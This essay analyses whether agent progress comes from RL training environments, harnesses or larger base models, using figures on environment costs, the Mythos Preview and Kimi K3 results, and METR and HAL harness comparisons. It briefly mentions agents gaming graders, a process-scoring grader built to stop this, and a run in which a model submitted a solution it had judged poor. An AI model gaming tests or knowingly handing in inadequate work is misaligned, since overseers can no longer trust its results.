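These figures help to explain why some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a minimum pass rate of a few percent. With 64 rollouts, a task with a 2% pass rate usually produces at least one success to learn from. At 0.1%, the lab would discard about 15 groups of 64 for each one it could use.

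Grading mistakes also do more damage on very hard tasks. When one rollout out of 64 passes, its advantage is about +7.9, so it has a large effect on the weights. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, the errors make little difference on a task that the model solves half the time. But on an impossible task, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 rollouts passes by mistake, and everything the model learns from that group is wrong. One vendor told Barber and Denain that a task with a zero pass rate is suspect unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

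The right task difficulty changes as the model learns. One of their interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, since some of the tasks it never solves at first become learnable later. The interviewee also suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Some researchers automate this adjustment. Jiaxin Zhang describes GenEnv, in which a second model writes the tasks and earns the most reward when the agent solves about half of them.

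Vendors also have to make their environments harder as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a company that sells environments for financial work, estimates that their complexity must roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Over two years, that would be an 8-fold to 16-fold increase.

RL therefore needs a capable starting model. Tobin cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's analogy, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, imitating examples is the frosting and RL is the cherries on top. In 2015 and 2016, Tobin said, researchers were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. Small models still have this problem. Jiaxin Zhang reports that in Endless Terminals, a project that generates command-line tasks, RL barely improved a small model unless it had first learned to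 imitate successful rollouts.

How well environment training works depends on the starting model, which complicates the case for it. Suppose an old base model solves a task 0.1% of the time and a new one solves it 2% of the time. With 64 rollouts per group, the share of groups that provide any learning signal rises from 6% to 73%, making the same environment about 12 times as useful. If this pattern is common, freezing the base model would also lose much of the gain from later environments.

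Advocates of training can reply that easier tasks work as stepping stones. A model that trains on tasks it solves 5% of the time may begin to solve tasks it previously couldn't, even with the same base model. This is plausible, but the training loop doesn't determine how many such steps a given base model can take.

### What an environment contains

Jiaxin Zhang divides an environment into a task, data that the agent can change, a set of tools, a grader, and the harness that connects the model to the rest. In one example, another language model plays a customer who wants to return an item to a shop. The agent receives the shop's return policy and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. At the end, the grader checks whether the order database is in the correct state and whether the agent followed the policy and gave the customer the right information.

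Programming was an early target because open-source projects already contain most of these parts. Kourabi and Patel write that SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories. A language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline then kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original changes.

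Engineers can also create tasks by breaking a functioning system. The SWE-smith project inserts bugs into working repositories until a test fails, then uses that test as the grader. Both methods can yield tens of thousands of tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

Office work has no comparable public archive of tasks with tests attached, so someone has to copy the application, fill it with believable data, write the tasks and decide what counts as success. According to Barber and Denain, one copy of a spreadsheet program can serve for hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

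Good office tasks need a lot of material. Halluminate built a benchmark of 88 tasks from anonymised private-equity deals, and practising professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. In one, the agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal keep changing. None of the seven frontier models the company tested in August 2026 averaged above 51%. The models left out required changes or relied on instructions that later emails had replaced. The company sells environments aimed at such failures, so it benefits from finding them, but they are also mistakes an office worker would expect from a careless assistant.

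### Prices and the limits on supply

Barber and Denain's interviewees, who spoke in early 2026, mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost about $20,000. A copy of a simple website also cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of the simple website copies, which would come to several million dollars at $20,000 each.

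The computing power used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that one training run costs $480 per task, assuming 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If a lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They conclude that a lab would be foolish to spend only $100 on a task when a poor one could waste $2,400 of computing power. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments.

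The figure is a projection they made in August 2025 for a year later. At the time, they thought rollouts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which put the cost near $500. They also used the price customers paid for the model Grok 4, because a lab could sell the same computing power instead. If that price included a profit, a lab's direct costs would be lower. The reasoning still holds at $500, but it then justifies a much smaller budget per task.

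Even at the higher prices, tasks are cheap next to the rest of a frontier lab's spending. Ten thousand tasks at $2,000 each cost $20 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly a thousand times as much. If money were the only constraint, labs could buy far more environments than they do.

The interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. One vendor said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Contractors may hand the writing to a language model. Engineers use AI to copy websites quickly, and the copies turn out to be full of bugs. A grader needs many rounds of testing before it is hard to cheat. Even heavily used tasks can have serious flaws. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's AI data companies, notes that OpenAI found substantive problems in 59.4%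 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it checked, though the other 362 may be better.

Automation can help with part of this. In one system that Jiaxin Zhang describes, a language model writes the code for an environment, tries to run it and repairs the errors, and more than 85% of the environments work on the first try. But working code doesn't guarantee a useful task. Endless Terminals keeps only tasks that a strong model solves at least once in 16 attempts, which removes about half of the tasks that pass the earlier checks. Adding more environments brings diminishing returns. In the Agent-World project, the average score roughly doubled as the number of environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off.

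### The market in late 2026

By the end of 2026, vendors were spending much more on environments based on real companies' records. The training company micro1 announced in October that it would spend $1 billion over 12 months on company data, financed by Citi and Hercules Capital. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) lists payments of more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. Ooak, a Paris start-up, pays between $50,000 and $1 million to license a company's emails, chats and project files. About 70 organisations have signed up, and Ooak's annualised revenue has reached $100 million, according to Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*.

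虎嗅网 reports that in China, one record of a user's behaviour in an application costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work costs around 10,000 yuan. These prices are for raw material, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier $200 to $2,000 for a finished task.

Expert labour is also expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering lawyers that rate for training work. At that rate, a task that took a lawyer five hours would cost $2,000 before review.

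Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment vendors in January 2026, and larger companies have since begun to buy them. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks, bought Deeptune in July. Deeptune's engineers had copied hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that a model can now learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, so environments have become the constraint (quoted in Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). His argument doesn't cover much professional work, where people disagree about what a good result is.

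Reported spending figures are easy to mistake for actual spending on environments. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. But that total includes evaluation and other data work as well as environments. So does the $500 million a year that China's six largest labs reportedly spend with American data vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed was only a possible budget. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimated in January that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC invests in an environment vendor,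 so it had little reason to understate the market.

Rising sales are weak evidence that environments work. 虎嗅网 reports that labs have begun to test whether purchased data improves a model and to blacklist vendors whose data is a mess, but labs also buy for fear of falling behind. Sales could even fall if environment training succeeds, and vendors might sell the most when models have to learn every job separately. As Shao notes in the article on Ooak, a model that applies what it learns from one task to related work needs fewer examples of that work.

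### Simulated and live environments

Advocates of this approach usually say that environments should be "realistic" or "real", but they mean several different things.

Most commercial training environments are simulations. The agent works in a copied application with invented or anonymised data, and nothing it does affects anyone. Some vendors combine many copies into a simulated firm. Bespoke Labs, for example, builds environments with large codebases, system logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as betting on better training environments over bigger models.

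Simulation suits the training loop because the environment can be reset. Comparing 64 rollouts requires 64 attempts from the same starting point, which an engineer can provide by restoring a copied order database before each attempt. A shop can't serve the same angry customer 64 times or take back mistaken refunds.

Simulated copies of real environments leave things out. Jiaxin Zhang mentions logins, limits on how often a program may send requests, and data formats that change without warning. In most simulations, nothing changes while the agent thinks, though a few, such as those in Meta's ARE project, let events continue. When a model plays the customer, it may behave so oddly that a good agent fails. The AutoForge system discards such rollouts instead of penalising the agent for them.

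Real company records make a simulation more believable, but they don't remove the need to simulate. Ooak can link an order to later records that show whether the goods reached the warehouse. If the agent orders from a different supplier than the company did, no record shows what would have happened, so the environment has to simulate the outcome. Records are therefore most useful for setting up the starting situation and much less useful for determining the consequences of choices nobody made.

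An environment can also be real in the sense that the agent trains in the *deployed harness*, the same software that customers will use. Even if the tasks are artificial, the agent learns to handle the actual tools, error messages and history summaries it will encounter in deployment.

Finally, the agent can learn from *live* interaction, in which its actions reach real websites, users or equipment. Fulford described Deep Research as learning to react to live information on the web. Reading the web is a fairly safe form of live training, since a search can be repeated and rarely changes the page. Kourabi and Patel credit selected user data with allowing the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Such data covers the work people want done, including requests that no task writer would think of. But learning from work done for users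 is harder than learning from searches, because each request happens once, and a user who accepts a code change may not find a bug in it until the following week.

Physical experiments are more expensive still. The start-up Periodic Labs is building a laboratory to supply the scores for RL from experiments. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while an AI lab can run and grade 64 attempts at a coding task for a trivial sum. Erdil and his co-authors would dispute that the sum is trivial. Live training will probably grow first where actions are cheap and reversible and results appear quickly.

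### Where the two approaches part, and where they meet

Engineers who favour pipelines and those who favour end-to-end training disagree about where human effort should go. Osmani splits a long task between a planner and an executor. An advocate of end-to-end training would instead collect tasks on which agents get lost, write a grader and let the model learn its own approach through training.

With the trained approach, someone still has to anticipate which situations the tasks should cover and how an agent could cheat. That effort is clearly worthwhile for the login bug, because a few tests can confirm that a fix works even if the engineer would never have thought of it. But for a market-research report, a rubric may miss as many cases as a graph does.

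Some graders also bring back hand-written steps. The start-up Plato scores both the result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). This makes it harder for an agent to score well by gaming a test. But the more closely a grader prescribes the agent's method, the less room the agent has to discover a better one, and discovering better methods was the original attraction of training on the outcome.

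Anyone with access to a model can rewrite a harness in an afternoon, while RL requires control of the model's weights, a supply of tasks and a lot of computing power. OpenAI offers a service that trains its models on a customer's own tasks, but Kourabi and Patel considered it unstable and too expensive for most customers. Start-ups offered similar training for about a fifth of the price, often using the smaller open models in Alibaba's Qwen family. A company may therefore have to give up a stronger model to train one on its own workflow.

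Companies that control both the model and the product face a less stark choice, because they can train the model inside the harness they plan to ship, as Cursor does with its Composer models. Engineers still write the tools, permission checks and rules for compressing the history, while the model learns when to search, when to run the tests and what to do after an error. Jiaxin Zhang says researchers do a modest version of this as standard practice, writing example rollouts in the harness's exact format and training the model to imitate them before RL begins.

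End-to-end training can make a harness component more valuable. A tool for restoring an earlier version of the code is of little use to a model that never calls it, but the model may learn to call it at the right moment after RL in a harness that includes it. Training can also make a component unnecessary, for instance if the model learns to check its work so reliably that a forced final check only wastes steps.

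In either case, part of the gain comes from how the model and harness work together. This doesn't affect the frozen-base test, which measures the new training and the new harness together, but a company that wants to know which to fund next has to test them in combination.

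## The case for base-model scale

Supporters of base-model scale argue that pretraining improves an agent at nearly everything at once. A larger network trained on more text tends to be better at law, debugging and following long email threads. By contrast, training in an environment built from private-equity contracts mainly improves a model at revising contracts, and a better test runner does little for an agent that books travel.

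This breadth matters because real jobs mix skills, so a modest improvement on every benchmark can be worth more than a large improvement on one. Suppose a job has ten parts that each need a different skill, and the agent gets each part right 90% of the time. It completes the whole job 35% of the time. If training in an environment makes the agent perfect at one of the ten skills, that figure rises to 39%. If a better base model halves the error rate on all ten, it rises to 60%. However, a larger model won't necessarily halve errors, and a lab can build more than one environment.

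Supporters also argue that a stronger base model makes every later stage of training work better.

### What reinforcement learning needs from the base model

A model learns nothing from RL on a task it never solves. The base model therefore matters most on long tasks, where a small improvement in the success rate per step can greatly increase the number of tasks completed. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one failed step ruins it, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time before RL begins. About 0.6% of its rollouts succeed. If a better base model gets each step right 97.5% of the time, about 8% succeed, 13 times as many. With 64 rollouts per task, the chance of at least one success rises from 32% to over 99%. On a 20-step task, the two models would succeed 36% and 60% of the time, so both would have plenty of successes to learn from.

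The starting point also affects how quickly the model learns. In the simplest case, the model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and training adjusts the log-odds of success, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in whichever direction raises the average score. The average score is $p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=k\,p(1-p),$$

where $k$ is the learning rate. Solving this equation shows that a model starting at 0.1% takes about 18 times as long to reach 50% as a model starting at 2%. Normalised advantages give rare successes more weight, which can cut the ratio to about five. Models also learn from related tasks, so these figures probably overstate the delay in practice.

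Developers plan pretraining to support later RL. Microsoft AI (2026) emphasised science, mathematics and coding when midtraining its model MAI-Thinking-1, to give RL a strong foundation. It says the stages before RL supply broad knowledge but don't specify how the model should behave or solve long tasks. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, similarly treats pretraining as the source of tendencies that post-training turns into agent behaviour.

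Applied Compute, which offers RL training on other developers' models, tested the idea more directly by training a coding agent on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Within a day, the agent matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. The company says larger models generally improve faster on new tasks. This fits the theory, but the two models may differ in much more than size, and a day of training the larger one could cost more than several days of training the smaller. Applied Compute also has a commercial interest in showing that training Kimi K3 works well.

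### The mixed record of larger models

For years, each major model used far more computing power than the last, and the gains were so regular that researchers called them scaling laws. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many people found it disappointing and took it as further evidence that scaling had stopped working, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

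Later models seemed to support them. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that it wasn't much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Supporters of scale have a reasonable explanation for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it without the kind of RL that had produced o1, and if the benefits of a good base model appear mainly after further training, a large model with little RL should look like a poor investment. Grok 4 is harder to explain because xAI did use RL to train it to reason.

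Moonshot drew the opposite lesson from the same period. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, it argued that open models had stayed near 1 trillion parameters while RL methods improved, and that applying better methods to a base of the same size would hit a ceiling. Kimi K3 therefore has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, compared with 1 trillion and 32 billion for Kimi K2. Moonshot also says that changes to the network's design and data made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Comparing K3 with K2 therefore can't separate the effect of a larger base from the effect of better design and data.

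### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills. It scored far above Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks and is now the main disputed case in the argument about scale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model measures the jump with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models before a chosen point and another to the scores after it. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic used as the dividing point.

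At the top of that range, Anthropic made more than eight months' worth of ordinary progress in the two months after it released Opus 4.6. But in that case, the steeper trend depends on Mythos Preview alone, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure that model precisely. Anthropic later estimated that the model was about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead.

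A much larger network is an obvious explanation, but the system card gives no parameter count. Outside observers have guessed 10 trillion or more. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. This is indirect evidence of size because larger models cost more to run, but a company can also charge more because a model is better or because computing capacity is scarce. A larger network is likely, but the price and the outside guesses are weak evidence of how much larger it is.

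Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, provides better evidence because it landed almost exactly on the old trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. If Anthropic had instead found a much better post-training method, it would probably have used that method on Opus too.

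The gap also lasted for some time. In May, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos Preview's successor.

This is probably the best public evidence that scale mattered, but it assumes that the Opus models are smaller than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, and that they had comparable post-training. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 before a new method was ready, and nobody outside the company knows whether the later Opus models received the same training as Mythos Preview.

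Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved to check that earlier AI models hadn't done much of the work. It keeps the details of the research secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the advance was in pretraining, RL, or a technique that made a larger network practical to train.

### The jump in cybersecurity

The improvement was especially large in cybersecurity. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

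Outside evaluations also found a jump, but a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and places Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

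Some observers think RL on security tasks caused this spike. They attribute only broad but modest gains to the larger base model, since that is what larger models usually bring. When one skill improves far more than the rest, the cause is usually training aimed at that skill. Security tasks suit RL because a program can check whether an attempt worked. The results roughly fit this explanation, with very large gains in cybersecurity, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas. But the explanation is a guess from outside the company.

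In Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview's security skills, Carlini and colleagues write that "we did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and that the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on any security-related tasks, but the original statement doesn't rule out such training. Ordinary coding tasks often include security bugs, and a model that learns to fix them also learns something about how they work.

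Anthropic's statement is good evidence that it didn't deliberately train the model on cyberattacks, since Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do. But the statement isn't evidence for scale over RL, because RL on ordinary coding tasks could have produced the same general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Epoch AI notes that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. If both versions came from the same pretraining run, which is likely but unconfirmed, post-training produced a good part of the model's lead over GPT-5.5. That post-training may still have been general rather than focused on security.

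### What Moonshot found when it removed security data

Moonshot ran a more informative experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It built the model on the same base as K3 and gave it substantially more RL across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). As post-training grew, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the RL mix.

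To limit misuse, Moonshot removed this material from both stages for the released model but kept general coding tasks. It also tested a version trained with the material left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws.

| Model | Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Original post-training | 33.3% |
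| K3.1 Pro, released | More RL, security material removed | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro, unreleased | More RL, security material kept | 90.5% |

The released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points gained over K3, or 83%. This share slightly overstates how much of the gain it kept, because a score above 90% has little room to rise. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model kept about 73% of the gain when measured in doublings of the odds of success.

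By either measure, most of the improvement remained without the security material, so it probably came from general coding and agent skills. This makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable, since it shows that a model can gain a lot of cybersecurity skill without targeted training. However, the filter probably wasn't perfect, and general coding tasks teach some of the same skills as security tasks.

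The experiment doesn't show where the general skill came from. All three versions have base models of the same size, so a larger base can't explain the rise from 33.3% to 81%. This seems to be evidence for RL, but Moonshot didn't publish results for the same training on a much smaller model. If that training would have achieved little at 300 billion parameters, then K3's size was also necessary.

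The base model also changed somewhat. Moonshot removed material from midtraining, so it must have repeated or extended some of that stage. Some of the gain could therefore have come from better midtraining rather than RL.

K3's earlier results show that a large base model isn't enough. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports tests in which K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of exploiting browser flaws but fully succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison fully succeeded on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that ran the tests, caution that K3's overall cybersecurity estimate is less certain than other models' because it comes from this one benchmark.

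### What labs spend on computing and environments

Labs spend far more on computing power than on environments. OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026 is 19 times the yearly environment budget Anthropic had discussed. The figures are from different companies, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

Research computing is also used for RL and experiments, so this gap may not show that labs value pretraining more, although supporters of scale sometimes treat it as evidence that they do. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, says labs use a lot of computing power to find out which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long pretraining run.

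At $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys 500,000 environment tasks. Erdil and his co-authors estimate computing costs of $2,400 per task, so training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion, or about 6% of a $19 billion budget. This rough calculation leaves out RL experiments, failed runs and tasks that labs generate for themselves, so RL's actual share could be several times higher. Even so, environment training could grow a lot before it used most of a large lab's research computing.

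Budget shares are a poor guide to importance. A lab may spend little on environments because good ones are scarce or because a small number is enough. Importance depends on how much another million dollars would add in each area, which total spending doesn't measure.

A lab's decision to pretrain a new base model is better evidence of what it expects from scale. OpenAI reused one base model through a long period of post-training progress, but in September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat GPT-5's cut in training compute. Mythos Preview is probably larger than the Opus models, and Moonshot nearly tripled the size of its base model for K3. If these inferences are right, labs that had already gained a lot from RL still thought larger base models were worth training. They could be wrong, and a lab can also want a larger base model because it expects more from RL.

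### A better base model without a larger one

Labs can also improve a base model by training it on better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that better data probably accounts for most of the efficiency gains usually credited to algorithms. He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which is based on experience rather than detailed measurements. Over time, developers have replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and often synthetic data, chosen for the tasks they care about.

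Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. His figure includes post-training, so it doesn't measure how quickly base models alone have improved. He also counts RL environments as data spending, so a claim that "data" drives progress can support training in environments as well as better pretraining.

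Dwarkesh Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested pretraining separately. They took a representative public model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small networks with different combinations of the two. They measured how much less computing power the newer data and designs needed than the 2019 versions to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

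Using the 2025 design and data together gave a measured improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate savings would give about 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes in pretraining methods.

These results may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han used at most $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations per training run, which is tiny by current standards. They suggest that careful filtering matters more for small networks, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. They also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, so developers can't keep making similar gains from filtering forever.

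Still, the experiment shows that a base model can improve substantially without more parameters or computing power. This weakens the case for scale in the narrow sense, but it doesn't support the thesis that harnesses and post-training drive progress, because gains from better pretraining data count as base-model gains in the frozen-base test.

Better data can also depend on larger models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and used 3% as much computing power for training. The 3% figure excludes the computing power used to train the teacher. A company that runs only small agents may therefore still benefit when another lab trains a larger base model.

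## Do harness effects last as models improve?

The choice of harness can matter a great deal at any one time and still add nothing to growth. Let $P$ be the logarithm of the useful work that the best current model delivers in a plain harness, and let $G$ be the amount that the best available harness adds to that logarithm. Between an earlier date (0) and a later one (1), the logarithm of useful work grows by

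$$(P_1-P_0)+(G_1-G_0).$$

A comparison of harnesses at one date measures $G$, but growth depends on the change in $G$. Harnesses keep contributing to growth only if their advantage widens. If models learn to perform well without them, the advantage narrows.

Estimates of $G$ vary even at a single date, from almost no gap between harnesses in some comparisons to gaps of 28 or 36 percentage points in others.

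### METR's comparison of commercial and general harnesses

METR measures most time horizons with two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before every action, one subagent advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated one. Some readers suspect that METR's figures are too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and tuned them to their own models.

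In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with its earlier measurements, which used ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. To account for chance, it drew many random samples from the results (bootstrapping) and recalculated the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, so METR could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

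METR also looked for technical reasons why the commercial harnesses might have done badly. It read transcripts of tasks where they fell far behind, and it rescored runs where the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It had given Opus a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million in every harness. Opus's score in Claude Code was still rising near the end of its budget, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

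METR's comparison may understate the benefit of the commercial harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex might work much better in Codex than plain GPT-5 does, though METR's researcher doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. METR's adaptations of the two commercial harnesses were still rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that each model was in the better of METR's own two harnesses, which made METR's harnesses harder to beat.

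The most important limit of METR's test is that its agents worked alone, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to commit its changes "if you want", although nobody was there to answer. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at step four that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. A programmer watching might have told it to try another approach. METR's result is therefore good evidence about unattended work on similar tasks, but weak evidence about how much a harness helps someone who steers the agent.

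### Where the large gaps come from

Vats and Golev got a result close to METR's with two other models. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, they ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. The harnesses differed far more in token use. With 50 tasks, a gap of 8 points is four tasks, so this experiment could also have missed a modest effect. But it suggests that competent harnesses of the same kind tend to get similar scores.

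Much larger gaps appear when one of the harnesses suits the model badly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of many models tested in the same set of harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard, which requires an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code, a harness built for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, beat HAL's general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, that benchmark's specialised harness won 11 of 12. On web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

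In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Code did far better than CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, from the team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and its *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
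| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so a gap of ten points could easily be luck. A gap of 36 points almost certainly isn't. The HAL team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have started to get in the way of stronger ones. In both cases, the 36 points measure how badly CORE-Agent suits Opus 4.5 as much as how good Claude Code is. (The team later corrected grading errors in the Claude Code run and removed an impossible task, which raised that score to 95%. Comparing 95% with CORE-Agent's uncorrected 42% would exaggerate the gap.)

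A harness can also lose points because of the grader. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL's published results covered nine models, and the general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on the 41 tasks that involve the booking database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends. The general-purpose harness usually sent a closing message and quit, which often didn't count as an ending, so the benchmark graded only 51% of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. For the specialised harness, it graded 98%. When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rules, the general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error.

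This was still a harness effect in a narrow sense, since a different closing message would have raised the score. But if the agent had changed a customer's flight correctly, the customer wouldn't care whether the conversation ended in the approved way. Liu also found that most of the correction came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%.

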